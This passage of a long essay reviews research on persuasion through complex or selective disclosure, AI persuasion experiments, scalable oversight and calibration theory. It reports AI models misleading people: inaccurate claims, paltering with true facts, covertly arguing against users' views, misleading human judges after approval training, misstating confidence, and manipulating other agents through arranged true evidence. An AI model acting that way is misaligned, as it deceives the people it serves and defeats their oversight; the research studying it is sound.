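| Real receivers | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 |
| Simulated, no bias | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| Simulated, 12.6% naive | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| Simulated, overconfident | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 |

Even unbiased receivers guess too high when the number is low, because someone who misreads a 1 can only err upwards. They offset this by distrusting high totals. Weighted by how often each number occurred, their errors nearly cancel, leaving an average error of about 0.1, while real receivers guessed at least 0.3 too high on average. Overconfidence explains most of the difference. Naivety explains very little, and adding it to a model that already includes overconfidence hardly changes the fit.

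Jin and colleagues made a stronger claim in an October 2018 draft, where they wrote that receivers understand that complexity hides bad news, and blamed overconfidence alone. In the later version, they count the naive minority and say that naivety and overconfidence are both possible explanations. The simulations still favour the original explanation, although they treat all receivers as one average person, and nobody was paid for stating their beliefs accurately.

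An extra test with 70 of the participants gave a similar result. Jin and colleagues told them how common each answer would be, based on the real frequencies behind long reports, and gave them more sums. They still overestimated the 1s by 0.95 and the 2s by 0.82, compared with 1.33 and 1.27 in the game. With so few people, the improvement could be chance. If so, teaching consumers that companies bury bad news won't help them much, because most already know.

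### Is complexity worse than silence?

People can learn to distrust silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a similar game in which the sender either revealed the number or said nothing. Receivers who got no feedback weren't sceptical enough of silence, and senders withheld bad numbers. With feedback after every round, senders moved towards full disclosure.

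Feedback did much less against complexity. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the average length of a report fell only from 10.6 numbers to 8.8, and reports from senders who drew a 1 grew from 14.5 to 16.0. Receivers did improve, with their average miss on long reports falling from 1.3 to 1.0. The weak effect of feedback makes sense if the problem is overconfidence. Receivers who have just added up 20 numbers have to learn to distrust their own answer, which is harder than learning from a few bad rounds what silence means.

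Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested whether people see through silence more easily when it is selective. In their basic game, the sender has one number from 1 to 5 and may reveal or withhold it. In the main variant, the sender has two numbers, and revealing only one might make it look as if the other is low. Senders apparently expected this suspicion, since they revealed 1s and 2s 33.4% of the time, up from 16.5% in the basic game. But receivers were no more suspicious than before. In both games they guessed about 3 for a withheld number, as if the sender had withheld it at random. The disclosure rates in the basic game imply that the withheld numbers averaged about 2. Senders revealed more low numbers in the variant because they feared a suspicion that receivers didn't have, so they might reveal fewer if they learned this.

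Vague statements fall between silence and complexity, because they are easy to read but leave something out. In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) gave senders in Munich a number from 0 to 5. One group could report any range that contained the number, and the other had to state it exactly or say nothing. A sender with a 2 does best by saying "between 2 and 5", much as the tenth-ranked college calls itself a top-ten college. Senders worked this out, and for nearly every number the most common message was the range from that number up to 5.

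A fully sceptical receiver assumes the bottom of the range. A naive one takes the middle. Guesses clustered at exactly these two points. On average receivers guessed a quarter of the way up the range, when the true number was 13% of the way up. In the group that had to be exact, they guessed 33% of the way up after a silence, when the truth was 25%. By Deversi and colleagues' criterion, slightly more than half of receivers were naive. (Their text gives 57% as the sophisticated share, but their own breakdown shows that this is the naive one.)

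Unlike the players who overrated their arithmetic, these receivers had nothing to compute and failed to ask why the sender had chosen that range. So some listeners don't draw the inference from the sender's choice, while others draw it and then override it with their own reading. A sender who writes a long, difficult report may benefit from both mistakes.

### Readers with an AI assistant

A calculator is the obvious remedy for overconfident addition, and a language model might similarly help people read annual reports. Researchers are starting to test this. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI Summarized Disclosures* describes a field experiment that gives small investors AI summaries of companies' annual reports to see whether the summaries make the information easier to process. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, describes a 2024 study by Alex Kim and colleagues in which participants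 receive either the raw transcript of a company's earnings call or a summary that ChatGPT wrote for readers with a particular level of financial knowledge.

In both studies the companies had already written or spoken the text, so neither study can show how companies would write if they expected every investor to use an assistant.

Whether an assistant helps the reader depends on how it handles the hard parts. In the example with ten clues, an assistant that decodes all five dense pages brings the reader to 0.5, the correct figure, but one that writes a summary leaving out whatever it finds obscure brings the reader to 0.88. A reader who sees only that summary also loses a warning sign, because they can't tell that half of the original was unreadable.

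### Evidence from real markets

In the best-known study of company reports, the accounting researcher Feng Li found in 2008 that American firms with lower earnings file annual reports that are longer and harder to read. Managers may be burying bad news, as many concluded, but losses also often take more explaining than profits do, and a firm in trouble may have more to report. Li also looked for a straight-line relationship between earnings and readability, as is usual, and Aghamolla and Smith's results suggest that this misses the complicated reports of firms that are doing very well. According to Jin and colleagues, the average American annual report grew from about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013, and bad news can't explain all of that growth.

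Online prices give somewhat clearer evidence of intent. Jin and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Glenn and Sara Ellison of internet retailers that advertised a low-quality product at a very low price on a comparison site, then tried to sell customers who clicked through a better version at a higher markup. The low price was true, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the arrangement, although loss leaders are also an ordinary way to attract customers. Another study followed a ticket website that stopped showing its fees upfront and disclosed them only at the point of payment. Customers then bought more tickets and paid more for them. The researchers compared the same site before and after the change, so they could measure the effect without guessing anyone's motives.

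People also make expensive mistakes even when no one means to confuse them. In a study of 23,894 employees at an American firm, the health plans differed only in their premiums and in how they shared costs. Most employees chose a plan that was worse than another available plan whatever happened to their health, and the extra cost came to 24% of their premiums. If complexity alone causes losses this large, bad outcomes for customers are poor evidence that a seller meant to confuse them.

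### What the law says about buried truths

Article 7(2) of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 treats hiding important information, or giving it in an unclear, unintelligible, ambiguous or untimely way, as a misleading omission, whatever the trader's motive. The rule applies if the practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. The directive describes this consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, which sounds more like the sophisticated half of the Munich receivers than the naive half.

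American courts apply a similar rule, the *buried facts* doctrine, to what companies tell shareholders. A company hasn't properly disclosed a fact if it hides the fact in a very long document, or scatters the pieces so that a reasonable shareholder wouldn't see what they add up to. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), the Supreme Court took the related view that a company can't excuse a misleading statement by pointing to true details elsewhere if only a financial analyst would notice the conflict. The reader's ability is therefore part of the legal test, whereas Grossman and Milgrom assumed it. Deversi and colleagues quote a similar distinction for witnesses, from a 1942 opinion by Judge Learned Hand about a man who had testified to part of his story and then refused to go on. Hand wrote that the law let the man suppress the truth, but "that does not mean that it is a privilege to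 ...".

Stricter rules about form can lead senders to disclose less often if they can still stay silent. When Deversi and colleagues banned vague messages, senders disclosed something only 51.5% of the time, down from 75%. Naive receivers still made smaller mistakes. For receivers as a whole, the improvement was statistically clear only after the researchers excluded senders who had acted against their own interests. Requiring senders to disclose, and to do so plainly, avoids this trade-off. Jin and colleagues suggest that requiring simplicity may matter as much as requiring truth.

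All these rules depend on someone finding the buried fact and showing it to a court. That can be done when the fact is a fee in small print or a footnote on page 200. A bank that hid its worst loans in a pattern across thousands of published pools would face much less legal risk, because a buyer who couldn't find the pattern would have no evidence of it.

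## How large is the gap between human listeners and today's AI systems?

An AI system today could outmatch a human listener in four ways. It could search more facts for ones that help its case, predict more accurately how a particular person will react, produce arguments faster than anyone can examine them, and make claims the listener cannot judge. Experiments with tens of thousands of people have roughly measured each of these advantages. So far, speed seems to matter most, and knowledge of the individual surprisingly little. But hardly any of the experiments require the AI to be truthful, so they show only indirectly what a truthful AI could do.

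### Searching for facts and predicting the listener

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. On average, their ratings moved 9.4 points further towards the AI's side than those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

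One part of the study comes close to measuring the value of search. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a given reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open models but only about 0.6 points to the effect of the leading commercial ones, possibly because their drafts were too alike to offer much choice. A dozen drafts is a tiny search compared with the 10¹⁵ ways of choosing among 50 facts, so these figures are weak evidence of what a much larger search would add.

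Personalization helped even less, adding 0.43 points on average and no more than one point with any method. Some models received the listener's initial rating and their reasons for it, and others also trained on details such as age, gender and party.

The AI was most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

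The AI's claims tended to be less accurate when it made more of them. Overall, 81% of its claims were accurate, but one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions called for facts. In the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages for the whole study were 5.6 claims and 16%. Listeners in the most persuasive conversations therefore heard over three times as many accurate claims as the study average, and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

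The inaccurate claims apparently contributed little to the persuasion. For a given total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. The researchers also told one model to make things up, which didn't make it more persuasive. That test is weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Speed against the best human persuaders

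Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with human persuaders. The listeners didn't know whether their partner was an AI or a person. The human persuaders included the top performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

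| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI slowed to human speed | about 9.7 | 4.2 |

Forty-three of the debaters had eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved by about a point, which could be chance.

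Slowing the AI down made a much bigger difference. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to about 55 words and delayed by 92 seconds, the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed matters because it lets the AI make more factual claims. The slowed AI made about 12 per conversation, down from 37, and across 13 groups of conversations the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI while making far fewer. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of fewer than five. The slower pace also gave listeners more time to think of objections, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that extra time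 from the effect of fewer claims.

In a typical 14-minute conversation, the listener heard 37 claims, or about one every 23 seconds. Nobody can check claims at that rate, and the participants were very bad at sensing which partners were unreliable. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers did. People gave 21p more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI than after a neutral chat, and 7p more after talking to a canvasser. Most of these effects had faded by a follow-up five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable.

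### What if the AI has to tell the truth?

Neither study tested an AI that had to be truthful, and experiments that do are rare. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports one. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against the theory. The AI was free to lie to one group, while with another, recruited separately, it was instructed to "always use accurate and truthful arguments".

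| | Free to lie | Told to be truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief when it argued against | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| False claims when it argued for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |

The instruction clearly favoured the truth, but it limited the AI less than the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 suggests. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When the AI did as instructed, it kept 64% of the unrestricted version's effect, or between seven and eight points. A sender determined to mislead wouldn't change sides, so that range is probably a better guide to what one could achieve. It may be a little too high, since the AI might have changed sides on the theories that were hardest to defend truthfully.

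The AI still made an average of 0.7 false claims per conversation (5.9% of about 12 checkable claims), so most conversations, or close to it, contained one. But these false claims don't seem to explain the effect, because even the most accurate quarter of the conversations raised belief by 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues think the AI was *paltering*, or using true statements to mislead. It could pick out suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two true claims side by side so that they implied a false one.

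By the averaging rule, an ideal listener who knew that the AI would argue for the theory whether or not it was true would expect, on average, no change in their belief. The real listeners came to believe more strongly in the theories, about nine in ten of which were false. They presumably took the AI for a neutral source, which is the same mistake as treating three selected coin flips as a random sample.

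Listeners do better when someone tells them how the sender works. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom first read a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their opinions by about half. Telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable further difference, although an ideal listener would find that very useful. Some of the remaining change may not be persuasion, because the AI nearly always argued against the person's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time anyway.

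None of these experiments measured cherry-picking directly. To do that, researchers would need a list of the relevant facts available to the AI and a count of the ones it left out.

### Eight weeks of ordinary conversation

People in these experiments discuss a topic because researchers pay them to. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments under such conditions with 19,145 people and found that leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

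Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters to use for their own purposes. For eight weeks, one group used a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary version for eight weeks, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

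The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points of support. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

Most of the covert group saw very little of the argument. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of their conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did raise it, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even so, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than others did and were less willing to keep using it.

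The persuasion bound assumes that the message reaches the listener, and in ordinary life it often doesn't. Velez and colleagues' result is therefore reassuring when a company wants to shift opinion on a subject its users rarely mention, but much less so when someone asks an AI system whether to buy a product or approve a plan, because that person has started the conversation and wants a detailed answer. The experiment also didn't test whether the AI's truthfulness matters.

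### When the judge is weaker than the system

Someone who has to approve an AI system's work reads it more carefully than a survey participant would, but may understand it less well than the system does. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval, a standard method, and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. People accepted more of the wrong answers once the models had been trained this way, although the models had hardly improved at the tasks.

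Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. They had AI systems of different strengths play games in which one side oversees the other, and rated the systems on the Elo scale used in chess. A gap of 400 points normally means the stronger side wins about ten games in eleven. In a debate game, oversight across a gap of that size succeeded 51.7% of the time, and less often across larger gaps. Both sides were AI systems, so the figure doesn't directly measure how a human judge would do.

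Some work is hard to judge even without a large gap. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. *TASTE* then had them discuss their disagreements, and kept 92 pairs where they were confident and the scores were well apart. It estimates that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice in 77% of these pairs.

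The best AI judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed in 60% of pairs, and most models did little better than guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 is newer and more capable than the model that wrote the proposals, but that didn't make it a good judge. The researchers may not have judged as well as they could have either. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

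### Listeners with an AI reader of their own

Human listeners can now use AI systems too, which closes much of the gap for false claims. In the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, a model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with professional fact-checkers' ratings. A listener with such a model could check all 37 claims in a conversation. Corrections by AI also work. After GPT-4o had been free to lie in favour of a conspiracy theory, a second conversation rebutting its false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

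A truthful sender makes no false claims to rebut, so the reader has to look for what the sender left out. Omitted facts are often easy to find if they are public. But the reader can't find facts that only the sender has, and it probably can't detect a well-made booby trap in a bank's loan pools. If the sender is a stronger system, it may also know relevant facts that the reader wouldn't think to look for.

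AI readers can also make the same mistakes as people. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to select true fragments from Twitter reports of six news events and arrange them to suggest a rumour without stating it. For example, the posts about the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo said that a police officer was there near the beginning, and later said that he had died. The reader concluded that he was the first victim, which the posts didn't establish.

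Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted more than 65% of the 1,090 rumours. A rumour here is a claim that the posts didn't establish, so some of the accepted ones may have been true. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full procedure of drafting, ordering and revising the posts succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 27% when a single model wrote them from one prompt.

The models still accepted more than half of the rumours when five readers voted, or when another model reviewed the readers' reports alongside the original posts. Voting helps only if each reader is usually right and they make different mistakes. If five readers are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 16% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it is still wrong 30% of the time. If each is wrong 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong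 84% of the time.

Giving the reader a narrower question did help. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the rumour once all the assumed connections are removed. When four of the models received the monitor's assessment, they became 5.6 to 29 percentage points more accurate at deciding which claims to accept. The monitor suits simple claims, such as a number or a name, better than conclusions that depend on combining several pieces of evidence.

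A listener also has to trust whoever runs the reader. The assistant that covertly argued about basic income also answered people's everyday questions, and after eight weeks its users trusted it about as much as users of the ordinary version trusted theirs.

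## What guarantee is left to a listener who knows its own limits?

A listener who can't compute a posterior can still keep a record of how confident they were in each claim and whether it turned out to be true. If that record is good enough, the persuasion bound holds for them too, however they arrived at their beliefs.

### The bound without Bayes' rule

Weather forecasters are *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days when they say "70%", and likewise for every other figure. The persuasion bound needs only part of this, namely that among the claims to which the listener assigns probability at least q, at least a fraction q are true.

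That leaves at most (1−q)/q false claims in this group for every true one. Let p be the fraction of all claims that are true. The true claims in the group are at most a fraction p of all claims, so the false ones are at most a fraction p(1−q)/q. Dividing by 1−p, the fraction of all claims that are false, gives the original bound.

Suppose p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, and that 100 of 1,000 claims are true and 900 are false. A listener who becomes confident of all 100 true claims can also become confident of at most 11 false ones before fewer than 90% of the claims it is confident of are true. So at most 1.2% of the false claims succeed, as before.

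This version doesn't mention the sender's strategy, and p is now the real share of true claims, not the listener's prior. But the listener has to stay calibrated while the sender tries to prevent it. Someone who is well calibrated about newspaper reports may be badly calibrated about a salesman's claims. Small lapses in calibration do limited damage. If only 80% of the claims held at 0.9 are true, 25 false ones can get through instead of 11.

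### Keeping the prior

The simplest listener of this kind keeps their prior whenever they can't process a message. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) points out that a predictor who ignores all evidence and always reports the base rate is calibrated. An unreadable message can't raise this listener's confidence to q because it doesn't change their confidence.

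That remains true if the sender uses unreadable messages only for bad news, but the listener's prior is then too high for the claims in those messages. A buyer whose prior was already high enough to buy will make bad purchases, and should discount for hidden defects as the buyer who expects a booby trap does.

Ignoring messages also wastes true information. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and the other always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

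How much a listener loses by ignoring a sender depends on the sender. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a listener who tries to guess a string of bits and an AI sender who sees the string and wants the listener to guess "1" as often as possible. When the sender does what is best for itself, the listener's score is at most 1.5 times what they would get by guessing from the prior alone. If the bits are independent, listening to this sender gains them nothing. The listener would lose much more by ignoring an honest sender. With 100 independent fair bits, a listener guessing from the prior gets 50 right on average, while an honest sender could supply all 100.

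Messages that the listener partly understands are more dangerous than unreadable ones. Take the earlier claim with a prior of 0.5 and ten clues, and suppose the sender states every favourable clue plainly and encodes the rest. A listener who counts only the clues they understand never counts an unfavourable one, so their confidence can only rise. It passes 0.9 at the sixth favourable clue, which happens for 63% of true claims and 17% of false ones, although the bound allows only 11% of false ones. Only 79% of the claims they hold at 0.9 or above are true.

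If this listener ignored the message and kept their prior, they would avoid the error but would be right about the claim only half the time. Someone who could read all ten clues would be right 73% of the time. A listener can safely use part of a message if the sender has no influence over which part. For example, an auditor who can't read a 3,000-page report can pick 30 pages at random and study those.

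### A forecaster that no adversary can beat

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can stay calibrated in the long run with no prior and no understanding of the subject, whatever sequence of events an adversary chooses. The forecaster has to randomise, because an adversary who knows the forecast in advance can make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points (*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, 2022).

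The forecaster needs very little randomness. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* gives a method that only chooses between two neighbouring forecasts, so it hides just the last digit. In a simplified version, the forecaster uses multiples of 10% and keeps a tally for each, equal to the number of events that happened minus the number that the forecasts predicted. If some tally is zero, the forecaster uses that forecast. Otherwise, it chooses randomly between two neighbours where the lower one has a positive tally and the upper one a negative tally. Such a pair must exist because the tally for 0% can't be negative and the tally for 100% can't be positive.

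Suppose the 60% forecast has a tally of +4 and the 70% forecast has a tally of −2. If the event happens, a forecast of 60% makes its tally worse, while a forecast of 70% makes its tally better. If the event doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. The forecaster says 60% a third of the time and 70% two thirds of the time, so the good and bad effects nearly cancel on average, whichever outcome the adversary picks. Over time the forecasts become accurate to within about one step of the grid, and a finer grid makes them more accurate.

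If a listener sets their probabilities this way, the persuasion bound still holds approximately in the long run, even when a sender with unlimited computing power chooses the claims and messages and arranges the facts. The coherent listener in Demski's trolling theorem lacks this protection, despite doing far more calculation.

So far this listener ignores what the sender says, but they can learn from it by keeping a separate tally for each type of message they can recognise, such as plain statements and dense annexes. If dense annexes usually accompany false claims, the listener can see this from the tallies without understanding any of the annexes.

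### When the guarantee doesn't apply

The method needs many rounds. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) proved in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the error generally shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of rounds. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes at least a hundred times as many claims, and a listener who keeps separate tallies for different types of message needs enough claims of each type. A listener deciding whether to approve one merger or one powerful new machine has no long series of claims to rely on.

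The guarantee also counts all claims equally, while the sender may choose which ones matter. Suppose each of the 100 true claims earns the listener $10, and each of the 11 false ones costs them $10,000. The listener loses $109,000 overall, even though they have stayed within the bound. Keeping a separate tally for high-stakes claims would help only if there are many such claims and the listener can recognise them in advance.

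The listener must also find out which claims were true. Nobody will ever settle the undecidable sentences in the trolling theorem, or many practical questions, such as whether a rejected research plan would have worked. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies repeated advice whose truth the listener never learns, and relates it to a model where the sender is committed only to how often it sends each message. For example, an investor could check that an adviser says "buy" on 30% of days, but not that these are the right days.

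Finally, the adversary must not be able to predict the random choices. A person who picks "random" digits in their head, or uses a weak random number generator, might not meet this condition against a very capable AI system. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, discuss a weaker form of calibration that spreads each forecast's error over neighbouring grid points. Methods without randomness can achieve it, so the adversary has no random choices to predict.

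### Checking the sender's record instead

Many listeners would rather accept the sender's stated probabilities as long as its record is good. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies a sender that knows the true probabilities, issues a forecast in each period, and incurs a large penalty whenever its past forecasts fail a calibration test. If the process behind the events is stable over time, the sender's best long-run payoff equals what it could get in Bayesian persuasion by committing to a strategy in advance.

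So this listener is as well protected as Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, even without a prior or any knowledge of the sender's strategy, but is also just as easy to exploit. The prosecutor could pass the test by saying "50% likely to be guilty" about 60 defendants in every 100 and "0%" about the rest.

In Jain and Perchet's weather example, each day has an 80% chance of the same weather as the day before, so an honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who instead says 60% or 40%, mixing the two kinds of day in the right proportions, also passes the test, but one who exaggerates the chances to 100% and 0% fails.

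A test with some tolerance lets the sender exaggerate a little. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) works out the best forecasts for a sender allowed a fixed average calibration error. When the sender cares only about what the listener does, these forecasts overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and are accurate in between. If the judge tolerates an average error of one percentage point, the prosecutor can say "50%" about 62 defendants instead of 60, although only 30 are guilty. In general, an average error of e raises the ceiling over all cases from p/q to (p + e)/q.

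A sender who knows nothing can still build a calibrated record with Foster and Vohra's method, so the record isn't evidence of knowledge. It also doesn't guarantee honest reports. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that any calibration score that meets even a very weak requirement for distinguishing calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones will sometimes reward a forecaster for misreporting. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a current language model played a two-period game in which it had an incentive to misstate its confidence. It misstated its confidence at nearly every level of belief, always in the same direction, even when the researchers gave it perfectly calibrated beliefs to report.

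Some other simple rules protect the listener less than the calibration test does. One is to respond to each signal with the action that would have had the best payoff after that signal in the past. In one of Jain and Perchet's examples, the sender says "low" when the chance of an event is 20% and "high" when it is 80%, then swaps the two words halfway through. The listener judges each word by its whole history, so even at the end they think "low" means at most 50%, when it now means 80%. The sender's payoff averages about 2.55 per round, compared with at most 2 under the calibration test.

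*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) shows that a listener can prevent this by learning with *no swap regret*, which means that, looking back, they couldn't have done noticeably better with any rule of the form "whenever I did this, I should have done that". Anything the sender gains beyond the Bayesian persuasion optimum then shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, even if the sender knows exactly how the listener learns. Acting on calibrated forecasts is one way to have no swap regret.

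### Calibration against a limited set of tests

A listener can be calibrated overall and still be easy to fool about some subjects. Suppose 80% of the claims a listener believes with 90% confidence are about simple products, and 98% of those are true. The rest are about complicated products, and only 58% of those are true. Overall, 90% are true, so the listener is calibrated at that level of confidence. But a sender who sells only complicated products can fool this listener much more easily than the overall record suggests.

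*Multicalibration* requires the listener to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, including groups that overlap. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea to a broader class of tests. If a model predicts each patient's chance of surviving five years, a random draw with that probability gives a simulated outcome for each patient. The model is *outcome indistinguishable* for a class of tests if no test in the class can distinguish the real outcomes from the simulated ones with an advantage of more than some small ε.

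Dwork and colleagues define four levels, depending on what the tester can see:

- only the patients and their outcomes
- the model's predictions for those patients as well
- the model's answers about any other patients the tester chooses
- the model's code.

The second level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. If each test is a circuit of size s, a model of size about s/ε² can pass at the first two levels, however complicated the real world is. But at the third level, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, there are cases where no efficient model can pass, even though every test is efficient.

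A listener who knows its own limits has some justification for keeping its prior. Suppose half of all products pass their safety test and the manufacturer encodes each result in a large number. If the code is secure and the listener always gives a 0.5 probability that the product passed, no observer limited to efficient tests could show from the data that 0.5 was wrong.

But Dwork and colleagues warn that a model can pass every efficient test and still be wrong about individual cases. A sender that knows the true answers can exploit this. If the manufacturer offers the listener only products that will fail, every product that the listener rates at 0.5 will fail. The guarantee covers cases drawn from a fixed distribution and groups that the tests can recognise, but not a selection that the listener can't compute. Foster and Vohra's forecaster would eventually adapt to this selection, but only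 after seeing many of the products fail.

### Where calibration itself becomes too hard

Calibration takes little computation for yes-or-no claims, because forecasts in steps of 10% need only 11 tallies. For a question with 20 possible answers, there are about 20 million ways to divide 100% among them in steps of 10%. Hazan and Kakade proved that any method achieving even weak calibration in time polynomial in the number of outcomes and the precision would also give an efficient way to find approximate Nash equilibria. Researchers widely believe that no efficient way exists, so this growth is probably unavoidable.

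The proof uses a game in which each player has many possible moves. A forecaster predicts both players' moves, and each player responds nearly optimally to the prediction about the other. If the predictions are calibrated, each player is responding to what the other really does, which is roughly an equilibrium. A calibrated forecaster would therefore find one.

Checking calibration can be hard too. Qiao (2026) proves in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that it is NP-hard in general to compute how far a set of forecasts is from the nearest perfectly calibrated one, although an efficient method can approximate this distance as closely as desired. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can check whether forecasts over many outcomes are reliable for a broad range of decisions.

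A listener who knows which decision they face can ask much less of the forecasts. In *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025) require forecasts to be right on average only within each group of cases where the forecast leads to the same action. A buyer needs to check just two groups, the cases where the forecast leads them to buy and the cases where it doesn't. This gives the buyer no swap regret. The sender can efficiently find the most persuasive forecasts that meet this condition, so the buyer can't count on computational limits to constrain the sender.

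### Agreement between honest but limited parties

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two honest Bayesians with the same prior can't knowingly disagree. If each knows the other's probability for a claim, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson (2005) asked whether reaching agreement would take too much conversation or computation.

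About 1/(δε²) messages are enough to bring the two parties' estimates within ε of each other with probability 1−δ, however much each party knows. Whenever their estimates are more than ε apart, the next exchange lowers their expected squared error by an amount on the order of ε². That error starts at no more than one and can't fall below zero, which limits the number of such exchanges.

Aaronson also showed that parties with limited computing power can imitate this conversation by estimating probabilities from random samples and adding noise to their messages to hide small errors. Even an observer with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them from perfect Bayesians. The computation required doesn't depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When ε and δ are both 0.1, 1/(δ³ε⁶) is a billion, and Aaronson acknowledges that the procedure isn't practical.

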